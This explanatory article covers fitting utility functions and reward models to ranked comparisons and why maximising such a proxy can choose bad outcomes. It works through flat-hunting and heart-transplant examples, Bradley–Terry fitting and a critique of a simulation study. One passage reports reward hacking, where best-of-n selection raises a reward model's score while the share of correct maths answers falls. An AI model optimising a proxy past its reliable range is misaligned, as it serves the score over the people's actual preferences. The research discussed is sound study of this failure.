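# How reliably a utility function learned from ranked examples chooses good outcomes

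## What does it mean to choose by a utility function learned from ranked examples?

A utility function gives a number to each outcome a person might choose, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. An outcome can be a state of the world, the result of a policy or a piece of text. Hardly anyone can write down their own utility function, but most people can rank a few outcomes. Market researchers, decision analysts and AI developers therefore collect these rankings, fit a function to them, and use it to choose among outcomes that nobody ranked, often far more than a person could look through.

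### Four flats and two thousand listings

Suppose a woman wants to rent one of the 2,000 flats available in a city. She visits four and ranks them. The four flats in her order are the ranked examples, a finite set of outcomes that a person has put in order, possibly with mistakes.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Her rank | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 m² | 20 min | 1 | 55 |
| Q | 60 m² | 40 min | 2 | 50 |
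| R | 40 m² | 15 min | 3 | 45 |
| S | 45 m² | 45 min | 4 | 22.5 |

To fit the utility function, a programmer assumes that a flat is worth *w* times its size in square metres, minus the commute in minutes, and looks for a *w* that puts the four flats in her order. P scores above Q only if *w* is below 2, Q above R only if *w* is above 1.25, and R above S only if *w* is below 6, so any *w* between 1.25 and 2 reproduces her ranking. The programmer picks 1.5, which gives the last column of the table. Real fitting methods are more careful, but they also have to choose among weights that fit the ranking equally well.

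The fitted function is a learned proxy for her true utility function, which scores each outcome by her real preferences. The programmer cannot see the true function.

Finally, a program computes the proxy's value for all 2,000 listings and chooses the maximiser, the available outcome with the highest proxy value. Suppose this is a 140 m² flat an hour from her work. Its value is 1.5 × 140 − 60 = 150, compared with 55 for the best flat she visited. It turns out to be a converted warehouse floor with no windows, and a listing picked at random would probably have suited her better. All four flats she visited had windows, so her ranking carried no information about how much she cares about daylight, and the function has no term for it.

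This failure is contrived. If size and commute are most of what matters to her and the weight is about right, the same program finds in a second a flat that would have taken her weeks to find. The good case and the bad one differ in regret, which is the true utility lost by choosing with the proxy instead of with true utility. If the best of the 2,000 listings has a true utility of 90 for her and the warehouse floor has 10, her regret is 80.

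Market researchers work this way when they ask respondents to rank descriptions of products and then predict how a product not yet on sale would do. In decision aiding, an analyst asks a manager to rank some familiar options and applies the fitted function to unfamiliar ones. Developers of language models train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score a system's outputs, and then select high-scoring outputs or train the system to produce them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used an early version of this method. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The fitted function then served as the reward for training a simulated robot, which learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Researchers also apply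 the procedure to rules for sharing scarce goods. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues fitted a utility function to people's comparisons of a transplant system's yearly results and used it to design a policy for allocating donor hearts.

### An order has no distances in it

The numbers in the table are less precise than they look, because the woman only ranked the outcomes. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking as well as 55, 50, 45 and 22.5 do. Decision theorists call such a function ordinal, which means that its numbers can be changed in any way that keeps the outcomes in the same order.

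For any finite set of options, an ordinal utility function exists exactly when the person's preferences are complete (she can compare every pair) and transitive (if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, then she likes P at least as much as R). Someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla has no utility function over the three, although a fitting program will still return the closest approximation it can find. When the options differ in kind, completeness is more doubtful than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

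An order is enough for choosing among certain outcomes. It is not enough for choosing among gambles, and three holidays from the same article make the point. A traveller ranks Amsterdam lowest, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff highest. If all three are on offer, she takes Cardiff, whatever numbers represent her order. Now offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam. A chooser who maximises expected utility needs the numbers for this:

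- With Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 3 and Cardiff at 4, the coin flip is worth 2 and Bangkok wins.
- With Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok at 1 and Cardiff at 4, the coin flip is still worth 2 and now beats Bangkok.

Both sets of numbers fit her ranking exactly, but they lead to opposite choices. Ranking the three cities again would not determine which set is right, because a ranking does not show where Bangkok's value to her falls between the values of the other two.

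Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, measured that distance by asking about lotteries. Suppose a traveller can choose between Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok counts as 3/4. The result is a cardinal utility function, in which the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, so multiplying everything by 4 and adding 1 gives 1, 4 and 5, which is the same function on another scale. A cardinal utility function still does not allow comparisons between people. Two travellers can agree on every ranking and every lottery even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Adding or averaging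 several people's fitted functions therefore requires an extra assumption about how their units compare.

Learned utility functions are used to choose between gambles more often than the holiday example suggests. A language model that samples its answers gives each possible text some probability, so developers who train it to raise its average reward are choosing between gambles, and the sizes of the gaps between scores affect the result. Picking the single best text from a list requires only the order. Some fitting methods infer the gaps from comparisons by assuming that people answer less consistently when two outcomes are close in value. Even then, the zero point is undetermined, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

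Regret also depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, so a loss of 80 means nothing if the scale can be arbitrarily rescaled. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues on these grounds that average true reward is a less meaningful basis for measuring regret when researchers can learn people's preferences only through comparisons. A win rate avoids the problem because it counts only how often the chosen output beats one drawn from a reference, such as the unoptimised model.

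### Predicting preferences and picking a winner

A proxy can correctly predict the person's preferences on typical outcomes and still give its highest rating to a bad outcome.

"Typical" needs a reference point, which is the base distribution: the distribution from which outcomes come before anyone optimises anything. For the flat-hunter it is the listings as they stand, and for a language model it is the model's ordinary outputs. Prediction then has a standard yardstick in pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of outcomes that the proxy puts in the same order as true utility. Write *U* for true utility, *V* for the proxy and *D* for the distribution that supplies the pairs. The definition given by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, then amounts to

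$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{\{x,y\}\sim D}\big[\operatorname{sign}(V(x)-V(y)) = \operatorname{sign}(U(x)-U(y))\big].$$

Random guessing gets 50% accuracy when there are no ties. Accuracy uses only the order of the proxy's scores, so stretching their scale doesn't change it. Accuracy also depends on *D*, and Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a benchmark's pairs can mislead when the proxy will later score quite different outputs. The flat-hunter's proxy gets all six pairs among her four flats right. It may also do well on random pairs of listings, since nearly all listings have windows.

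A proxy's accuracy on pairs does not determine how good its maximiser is. Suppose a proxy orders 999 of 1,000 outcomes perfectly but puts the worst one on top. It gets only 999 of the 499,500 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 99.8%, yet its maximiser is the worst outcome available. A proxy that puts the best outcome on top and shuffles the rest has zero regret, although it gets barely more than half the pairs right. A real fitting procedure is unlikely to produce either of these. For reward models, the evidence on how closely accuracy and quality of choice are related in practice is mixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the optimised model, while *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its benchmark strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several outputs.

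*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) formally separates the proxy's error from the regret. It takes the proxy's average squared error on the base model's outputs as given and studies how small the regret can be.

Best-of-n falls between predicting preferences over typical outcomes and choosing the outcome that the proxy rates highest of all. A developer draws *n* outcomes from the base distribution and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. With *n* = 1 this is the base distribution, and larger values search harder. For a given *n*, the change in an outcome's probability depends only on its rank under the proxy. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its estimates on this fact. If a share *F* of the base distribution scores below some outcome, and ties are rare enough to ignore, best-of-n makes that outcome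 *nF*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times as likely as it was. For *n* = 16, an outcome at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely, and one at the 99th percentile about 14 times more likely. So as *n* grows, the proxy's errors in the middle of the distribution soon stop mattering, and the result depends on its errors near the top. Pairwise accuracy averaged over random pairs gives very little information about those errors.

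The general worry is much older than reward models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The popular wording comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, car dealership staff who are paid by the number of cars they sell may sell cars at a loss.

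The saying known as Goodhart's law does not specify when a proxy fails or by how much. A Goodhart effect is narrower, and experiments can detect it. It occurs when true utility stops rising, or falls, as someone selects outcomes for ever higher proxy values. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a threshold of selection pressure past which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. Schweisthal and colleagues plot such a curve for a reward model picking answers to school mathematics problems, in which the score climbs steadily while the share of correct answers peaks and then drops. A proxy can show a clear Goodhart effect and still choose better than a random draw from the base distribution, because true utility can fall from its peak without falling below its starting point.

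Zilberstein and colleagues described the results of a heart-transplant allocation system by six quantities, including life years gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. Twenty-six people from academic communities each compared about 40 pairs of such results, and an algorithm fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers. On ten further random comparisons per person, the fitted functions agreed with the answers 75.8% of the time, or 80.0% excluding comparisons that people called too close to call. About two thirds of the disagreements were near-ties, in which the function was off by no more than 0.1. The functions predicted people's answers decently, but the results were hypothetical and the group was small and unrepresentative.

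To make the 26 people's utilities comparable, the researchers scaled each person's weights to sum to one. They then averaged the weights and optimised an allocation policy for the resulting utility function. In a simulation with data from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the value possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But both percentages measure value with the fitted function, so they don't show whether the 26 people would approve of the policy's results if they saw them.

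The six quantities themselves are better evidence on that. The optimised policy beats the current one on five of them, most clearly on life years gained per donor (10.1 against 4.5), and does worse only on distance (731 miles against 610). Anyone who cares about these six quantities, and not very much about distance, should prefer the optimised policy whatever their exact weights. The case for the fitted weights in particular is weaker, because a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years, and ignores the other five quantities, reaches 92%.

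## How is a utility function fitted to a ranking, and what does the ranking leave open?

Any weight between 1.25 and 2 reproduced the flat-hunter's ranking, and the programmer picked 1.5. Published fitting methods use a rule instead. One family treats the ranking as a set of constraints and searches for a simple function that satisfies them. The other treats it as the result of slightly unreliable choices and searches for the function that makes those choices most probable. Both describe each outcome by features, which are numbers such as a flat's size and commute.

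### Fitting with a margin

The best-known constraint method in decision analysis is UTA, short for *utilité additive*, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, set out. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, describe how it works:

1. The person ranks a few outcomes.
2. The analyst assumes that an outcome's value is a sum with one term per feature, and that no term falls as its feature improves. He divides each feature's range into equal intervals and lets the term follow a straight line within each. The unknowns are the values at the ends of the intervals. The worst level of every feature counts as 0, and the best levels add up to 1.
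3. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, he writes an inequality: the higher outcome must beat the lower one by at least a small margin. Each outcome also gets two error terms, which can push its value up or down.
4. A linear program, a standard procedure for minimising a sum under such inequalities, finds the values with the smallest total error.

If the total error is zero, at least one function of this form reproduces the ranking. Usually many do, and Greco and colleagues call the choice among them "arbitrary" unless the person makes it herself.

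A simpler version drops the intervals. The value is a weighted sum of the features, neighbours in the ranking must be at least 1 apart, and the program finds the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values. The margin is necessary because the program minimizes the weights. If the higher outcome only had to score at least as much as the lower one, all the weights could be zero and everything would tie. If it had to score strictly more, there would be no smallest solution, since halving the weights never changes the order. A margin of 1 fixes the scale without excluding any order that a weighted sum can produce. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that weights that give the right order can be scaled up until every gap is at least 1.

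The margin does affect which weights come out, though. Suppose outcomes have two features and the person's true weights are (3, 2.5), so that an outcome (*a*, *b*) has a true utility of 3*a* + 2.5*b*. She ranks three examples correctly: (1,0) first, then (0,1), then (0,0). The constraints are

$$w_1 - w_2 \ge 1, \qquad w_2 - 0 \ge 1,$$

so the second weight is at least 1 and the first at least 2. The smallest weights are (2, 1), and they reproduce her ranking perfectly. Now offer the fitted function two new outcomes, (0,3) and (2,0). It picks (2,0) by 4 to 3, while true utility prefers (0,3) by 7.5 to 6. Her regret is 1.5.

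Her ranking implies only that both weights are positive and that the first is larger than the second. The right choice between the new outcomes depends on whether the second weight is more than two thirds of the first. The true figure is 83%, but the fit gives 50%, because the smallest weights place neighbouring outcomes in the ranking exactly 1 apart, while the true gaps are 0.5 and 2.5. If she also says that she prefers (0,3) to (2,0), the same rule returns weights of (4, 3), which puts the second weight at 75% of the first, high enough to make the right choice.

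The error is harmless for some sets of available outcomes. If she could have any outcome with both features between 0 and 3, (3,3) would have the highest utility under any pair of positive weights. The ambiguity left by the ranking matters when the available outcomes force a trade-off between features.

### Fitting with probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose the better outcome more often the larger its advantage. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. With *V* for the proxy, the probability that a person prefers *x* to *y* is

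$$\Pr(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(x)-V(y))}}.$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the model, a program searches for the function that maximises the likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities over all the person's answers. In practice, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The zero point is still arbitrary, so Han and colleagues make the values sum to zero.

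For the three ranked examples, four sets of weights give these probabilities:

| Weights | (1,0) over (0,1) | (0,1) over (0,0) | (1,0) over (0,0) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 73% | 73% | 88% | 47% |
| (3, 2.5), the true weights | 62% | 92% | 95% | 55% |
| (30, 25), ten times the true weights | 99.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 99.3% |
| (20, 10) | 99.995% | 99.995% | nearly 100% | 99.99% |

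The true weights fit the ranking better than (2, 1), and larger weights fit better still. There is no best fit, because raising the weights further always raises the likelihood. Han and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that a finite best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every outcome to every other. A single consistent ranking never meets this condition, because nothing beats the top outcome. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* lists as a drawback of the model that estimated probabilities can go all the way to 0 or 1.

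The usual remedy is to penalise large weights, and the penalty then determines whatever the ranking leaves open. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the weights approaches the ratio given by the margin method that minimises the sum of squared weights. This holds generally for this kind of fit when the answers contain no contradictions. Here that ratio is again 2 to 1, so the function again picks (2,0). A very heavy penalty does worse because the outcome (0,1) won one comparison and lost one, so as the penalty grows, its feature gets almost no weight relative to the other.

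A ranking also isn't a set of separate answers. Twenty ranked examples contain 190 pairs, and a Bradley–Terry fit that treats all of them as independent counts the same judgements many times over. The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating the ranking as a series of choices: the person picks her favourite from the whole set, then her favourite from what remains, and so on. If she ranks *n* outcomes with values *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub>, …, *u<sub>n</sub>* from first to last, the probability of that order is

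$$\prod_{k=1}^{n-1} \frac{e^{u_k}}{e^{u_k}+e^{u_{k+1}}+\dots+e^{u_n}}.$$

With two outcomes this is Bradley–Terry. With one clean ranking it runs off to infinity in the same way.

### Mistakes and circles

Mistakes in the answers can improve a probabilistic fit, because their frequency depends on how far apart the outcomes are in utility, while a ranking without mistakes gives only the order. Suppose the person compares each pair of the three examples 100 times, and her answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with her true weights. She will choose (1,0) over (0,1) about 62 times, (0,1) over (0,0) about 92 times, and (1,0) over (0,0) about 95 times. The weights that best fit these counts are close to (2.9, 2.4), and they correctly pick (0,3).

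This works only if her mistakes become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the formula assumes. If she misreads one question in ten, whatever the gap, she gets each pair right about 90 times. The fit then spaces the three outcomes evenly, with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, and picks (2,0) again. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, object that such noise models are mostly unverifiable, and that an analyst would have to know in advance how noise relates to strength of preference.

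Constraint fitting extracts no information from mistakes in the ranking. A flexible enough function reproduces them exactly, so a total error of zero doesn't show that the ranking is free of mistakes. If the person had accidentally put (0,1) above (1,0), the smallest weights would have been (1, 2), which would have picked the right outcome, (0,3), by luck. When the total error is above zero, no function of the chosen form reproduces the ranking. According to Greco and colleagues, the analyst can then divide the features into more intervals, ask the person to revise her ranking, or accept a function whose order is close to hers.

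UTA cannot start from circular preferences, such as preferring vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, because its input is a ranking. The person has to break the circle first. A margin method that works from separate pairs can take all three preferences, but no utility function can satisfy them all. The three required gaps in utility add up to 3, while the actual gaps around a circle always add up to 0, so the shortfalls add up to at least 3. The total is exactly 3 if all three flavours get equal utility, and also if they are ranked vanilla, chocolate, mint and the preference for mint over vanilla is overruled. Minimising the total shortfall therefore does not decide between these two solutions.

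Bradley–Terry does return a unique answer, because each flavour now beats another and Ford's condition holds. It gives all three flavours the same value, so it predicts that either flavour in a pair has a 50% chance of being chosen. A person with firm circular preferences and a person who flips a coin each time would therefore get the same fitted function.

### What twenty ranked examples can settle

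Twenty outcomes can be ordered in 20! ways, about 2.4 billion billion, so a full ranking carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(20!) bits of information, or about 61. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a person who starts with no order in mind needs at least 62 comparisons to produce the ranking. In the finished ranking, the 19 comparisons between neighbours determine the order of the other 171 pairs.

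A function of ten features that includes every square and every product of two features has 65 coefficients (10 for the features, 10 for the squares and 45 for the products). A ranking of 20 examples supplies only 19 inequalities, or less than one bit per coefficient. If no example's features are an exact combination of the others', a function with 19 or more free coefficients can reproduce any of the 20! possible orders, including a random one. A good fit is therefore not evidence that the function captures the person's preferences.

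When the function has few coefficients, the ranking is a better test of its form but carries much less information. A function with two weights can put 20 outcomes in only 380 orders, because each of the 190 pairs changes places just twice as the direction of the weights turns through a full circle. A ranking that fits such a function perfectly is decent evidence for the function's form, but it carries less than 9 bits of information about the weights.

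In the 65-coefficient case, the rule for choosing among functions that fit the ranking determines most of the result. When a standard solver minimises the sum of absolute coefficients under 19 inequalities, it returns a solution with at most 19 nonzero coefficients, so at least 46 of the 65 features, squares and products get no weight, whatever the person cares about. If two features rise and fall together in the examples, this rule tends to put all the weight on one, while minimising the sum of squared coefficients spreads it over both. Units also affect the result, because a size in square feet is a larger number than the same size in square metres and needs a smaller coefficient, which adds less to the sum.

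A feature that never varies among the examples gets a coefficient of zero under either rule. Even if the flat-hunter's programmer had included a term for windows, the preference for small coefficients would have given it no weight.

Fitting a utility function requires favoring some functions over others that match the ranking equally well. Favoring simple ones is reasonable when the person's preferences are simple in those features, but the ranked examples can't confirm that they are.

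### How many comparisons are enough?

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) separates two goals for the case where true utility is linear in a known set of features. The first is to predict a person's answers on new pairs drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. If the person makes no mistakes, the number of comparisons needed is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the error rate the analyst will accept.

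If the person comparing outcomes makes mistakes, efficient learning is no longer guaranteed for every distribution of pairs. Under Bradley–Terry noise, her answers are almost random when two outcomes have nearly equal utility. If the distribution supplies only such pairs, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the accepted error shrinks. Efficient learning is still possible if the pairs are spread out reasonably well.

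The second goal is to recover the weights, which matter more to a chooser who will meet unusual outcomes. Random pairs can fail completely at this. If one outcome in every pair is better on all features, anyone with positive weights gives the same answers, so even a million perfect answers contain no information about the trade-offs. An analyst who can construct the pairs does far better, because each question can cut the remaining range of one weight roughly in half. The number of questions needed for *m* features and an accepted error of ε is then of the order of *m* log(√*m*/ε). With ten features and an error of 0.01, that is about 65 questions if every cut is exact.

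Bradley–Terry noise helps in estimating the weights, for the same reason as in the 100 repeated comparisons. If the pairs differ in every direction of the feature space, the error in the weights shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve the error. Ge and colleagues credit this result to earlier work and extend it to a wider class of noise models.

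Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, work out how many comparisons it takes to find a person's whole ranking of *n* outcomes. In their model, each outcome is a point in *d* dimensions and the person prefers points nearer to her ideal. Linear utility is a special case. The number of possible rankings then grows like *n*<sup>2*d*</sup> instead of *n*!. If the analyst chooses each comparison based on earlier answers, a constant multiple of *d* log *n* comparisons is enough on average. Choosing pairs at random is very inefficient. With 20 outcomes in two dimensions, the answers for a random half of all pairs determine the full ranking at most a quarter of the time.

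The ranking of the 2,000 listings contains about 41 bits with two dimensions, but about 19,000 with no assumption about how the listings relate to each other. Without such an assumption, the flat-hunter would have to answer at least that many questions. She would also have to look at every listing, because her answers about some flats would carry no information about the rest.

Han and colleagues study this unstructured case with noisy answers, where every outcome has its own free value. The error in the estimated gap between two outcomes depends on how the comparisons connect them. If we treat each comparison as a one-unit resistor in an electrical network, the main part of the error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between the two outcomes. In a ranking of 20 outcomes, the resistance between top and bottom is 19 units if each pair of neighbours is compared once, but only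 0.1 if every pair is compared once.

Much less has been proved about utility functions that are neither linear nor completely unrestricted. The linear results cover polynomials, because a polynomial is linear in its terms, but the ten features in the earlier example become 65, and the analyst has to list the right terms in advance. Reward models are neural networks, and Ge and colleagues leave functions of that kind to future work.

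### When unlimited comparisons are not enough

Zhao and colleagues consider the case where data is not a constraint. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering and a mechanism that assigns each question to one of them. Training changes only the assignment. For every question and every pair of strategies, a labeller reports without error which strategy's answer has the higher utility. The goal is to maximize average utility over all questions.

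A small case, built like one of theirs, shows the difficulty. A model can't tell three questions apart and has to use one strategy for all of them:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it is nearly as good as the best | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| C, if it is barely better than the worst | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

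Strategy C comes second on every question in both versions, so the labeller gives identical answers. But C is the best choice in one version and by far the worst in the other. The standard method of training on human comparisons chooses A in both versions, because it amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points by rank.

Their theorem generalises this to any pretrained model and any training method that uses only preferences. For each combination, there is some utility function for which the best achievable average utility is at least on the order of √*k* times the trained model's, where *k* is the number of strategies. The theorem requires far more possible questions than the model has strategies or internal representations, so that the model can't treat each question separately. It holds even if all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the strategies' utilities add up to 1 on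 every question.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a bad utility function exists for each method but does not show how common such functions are. To argue that they occur in practice, Zhao and colleagues point to backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its reasoning. Like strategy C, backtracking is often unnecessary on a given problem but useful across many. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. This makes the mechanism plausible, but the labeller was a language model, and they did not train a model on its choices.

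Noise in the labeller's choices only partly solves the problem. If the labeller's mistakes follow the exponential Bradley–Terry formula, their frequency reveals the gaps in utility, and earlier work found that preferences are then sufficient. Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall can still be of the order of *k* under another version of the formula, where the chance of preferring an answer is proportional to its utility. A few direct ratings help more, and they cite a voting rule that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor if the labeller also answers some questions about actual values. The number of these questions grows only with the square of log *k*.

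The theorem also depends on what the person compares. The labeller compares answers to single questions, while the training method chooses one policy for all the questions. If people could rank whole policies by their overall results, the best policy would be at the top of the ranking. The heart-transplant study came closer to this, because people compared a whole system's results, but the researchers still had to fit a function to rank the policies nobody had seen.

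## What happened when such a function was tested against chance?

Nobody can look up a real person's true utility to check how good the outcome that a proxy rates highest is. A simulation makes this check possible by using invented preferences. A program draws a true utility function, derives a ranking from it, fits a proxy to the ranking, finds the outcome that the proxy rates highest, and looks up the true utility of that outcome.

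The SatisfIA project, a research team that designs AI agents to meet constraints instead of maximising a function, ran a simulation of this kind. Heitzig (2024) published it with Simon Dima in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. They concluded that choosing the option that scores highest on the proxy can be worse than choosing with a random function, though their figures support this only weakly.

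### One hundred invented people

Each simulated person cares about five quantities, and each quantity can take any value from −1 to 1. An outcome, which Heitzig and Dima call a state, is therefore a point in a five-dimensional box. True utility has the form

$$u(x) = f(x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{5}(1-x_i^2),$$

where *f* is a polynomial with powers up to the cube of each quantity. The program draws every coefficient of *f* at random between −1 and 1. The product equals 1 at the centre of the box and 0 wherever any quantity reaches −1 or 1. Heitzig and Dima included it so that the best state would lie inside the box and not on its edge.

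A run has four steps:

1. The program draws a true utility function and 20 example states.
2. The simulated person judges the utility of each example, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.1, and ranks the examples by these judgements. The agent sees only the ranking.
3. The agent guesses *f* by the margin method, with a margin of 1 and the smallest sum of absolute coefficients.
4. The program draws 1,000 new states and ranks them twice, once by the proxy and once by true utility.

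Heitzig and Dima did this 100 times and looked at where the proxy's favourite among the 1,000 states stood in the true ranking. It was in the top 100 in about a quarter of the runs, in the top 500 in about half, and in the bottom 200 in about a quarter. These figures also fix the shares in between:

| True position of the proxy's favourite | Share of runs | Share for a state drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
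| Top 100 | about 25% | 10% |
| 101st to 500th | about 25% | 40% |
| 501st to 800th | about 25% | 30% |
| Bottom 200 | about 25% | 20% |

### Is 25% worse than 20%?

Heitzig and Dima conclude from the last row that the learned proxy did worse than random. They argue that an agent that maximised a random function would land in the worst fifth only 20% of the time.

With only 100 runs, though, a gap of five points could easily be luck. If the true rate is 20%, the share observed in 100 runs has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so 25% is only 1.25 standard errors above 20%. Drawing states at random would put 25 or more of 100 picks in the bottom 200 about 13% of the time. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 34%. A test would need roughly 500 runs to have a good chance of telling 25% from 20%.

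The first row is much stronger evidence, and it points the other way. Here chance is 10% and the standard error is 3 points, so 25% is five standard errors above chance. Random draws would do that well about once in 77,000 sets of 100 runs. "About a quarter" is rounded, but even if the real count was only 20 of 100, random draws would do that well just once in 500 sets.

On average, the picks were about as good as random ones. Assuming they are spread evenly within each row of the table, the proxy's favourite ranked about 525th from the bottom on average, compared with 500th for a random draw, with a standard error of 29 places. The proxy picked excellent states much more often than chance would, mediocre ones less often, and may have picked terrible ones slightly more often. It would be fair to call it worse than random only if avoiding the worst fifth is the main concern, and even then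 the claim is unproven.

The chance baseline in all of these comparisons is picking each of the 1,000 states with equal probability, but a random function might not choose that way.

### The same ranking, the best state or the worst

The product in the formula probably explains why the picks were so extreme. The agent's proxy uses the same product and estimates only *f*, so it also falls to zero at the edges, and its highest values tend to lie near the centre. True utility is also large in magnitude there, but it can be positive or negative. At the exact centre it equals the constant term of *f* and has a typical size of 0.58, compared with 0.19 over the whole box.

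A version with one quantity, *x*, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a person correctly ranks three states, with 0.8 first, then 0.9, then 0.95. The agent multiplies 1 − *x*² by a polynomial, choosing the one with the smallest coefficients that puts the states in this order, at least 1 apart. That polynomial is a constant, because 1 − *x*² alone falls faster between 0.8 and 0.95 than it does when multiplied by *x*, *x*² or *x*³. The proxy is then about 10.8 × (1 − *x*²), which is highest at the centre, *x* = 0.

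Two people with different true utilities could both give this ranking. For the first, *f* is 0.3 everywhere, so true utility is 0.3 × (1 − *x*²) and the centre is the best state. For the second, *f* is *x*² − 0.3. Her true utility is 0.12 at 0.8, 0.10 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.95, which gives the same order, but at the centre it is −0.3, the lowest value anywhere. The agent receives the same three ranked examples from both people, fits the same proxy and chooses the centre for both, which is the best outcome for the first person and the worst for the second.

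Neither person ranked any state near the centre, which is normal in five dimensions. The states with all five quantities between −0.5 and 0.5 make up only 1/32 of the box. About 31 of the 1,000 test states fall in this region, but in 53% of runs none of the 20 ranked examples does. The state that the proxy scores highest therefore often comes from a part of the box where the person ranked no examples.

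### How hard was the task?

If *f* includes every combination of powers, it has 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 coefficients, but there are only 19 comparisons between neighbouring examples. As with the earlier 65-coefficient function, the fit sets most coefficients to zero (at least 1,005 here), although practically none are zero in the true function.

The method of smallest absolute coefficients works best when most of the true coefficients are zero. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, studied a similar method. It also looks for the smallest coefficients that agree with a set of yes-or-no answers, but it fixes the sum of the gaps instead of setting a margin for each one. They proved that if only *s* of *n* coefficients are nonzero, on the order of *s* log²(*n*/*s*) random comparisons are enough to recover their proportions to any fixed accuracy.

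The result also covers functions with many small coefficients, if *s* is replaced by an "effective sparsity", which is the square of the sum of absolute coefficients divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,024 coefficients drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the effective sparsity is about 768, so the theorem gives no reason to expect success with 19 comparisons. The theorem also assumes that the comparisons test the coefficients evenly in every direction, which comparisons of polynomial terms don't do. Plan and Vershynin show that learning can fail without this assumption. In their example, every feature is either +1 or −1, and a function with weights 1 and 0 always gives the same answers as one with weights 1 and ½, so collecting more answers can't distinguish them.

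The task is easier, however, than the number of coefficients suggests. Most of the 1,024 terms are products of high powers and hardly affect utility. The constant term supplies 38% of the average squared value of true utility, and the five linear terms supply another 27%. An agent that got these six coefficients roughly right would know a good deal about the person, and 19 comparisons provide some information about them. This may be why the proxy found the top tenth as often as it did.

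Errors in the ranking removed some of that information. The typical size of true utility is 0.19, so an error of 0.1 is about half as large as the utility the person is trying to judge. In nearly half of the box, utility is usually smaller than the error. By a rough calculation, errors of this size put about one pair of examples in five in the wrong order. The fit reproduces these mistakes along with the rest of the ranking.

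Heitzig and Dima report results for only this one setting. Runs with more examples, or with no errors in the ranking, would have shown how quickly the bad picks disappear as the agent's information improves.

### Shopping with the wrong values

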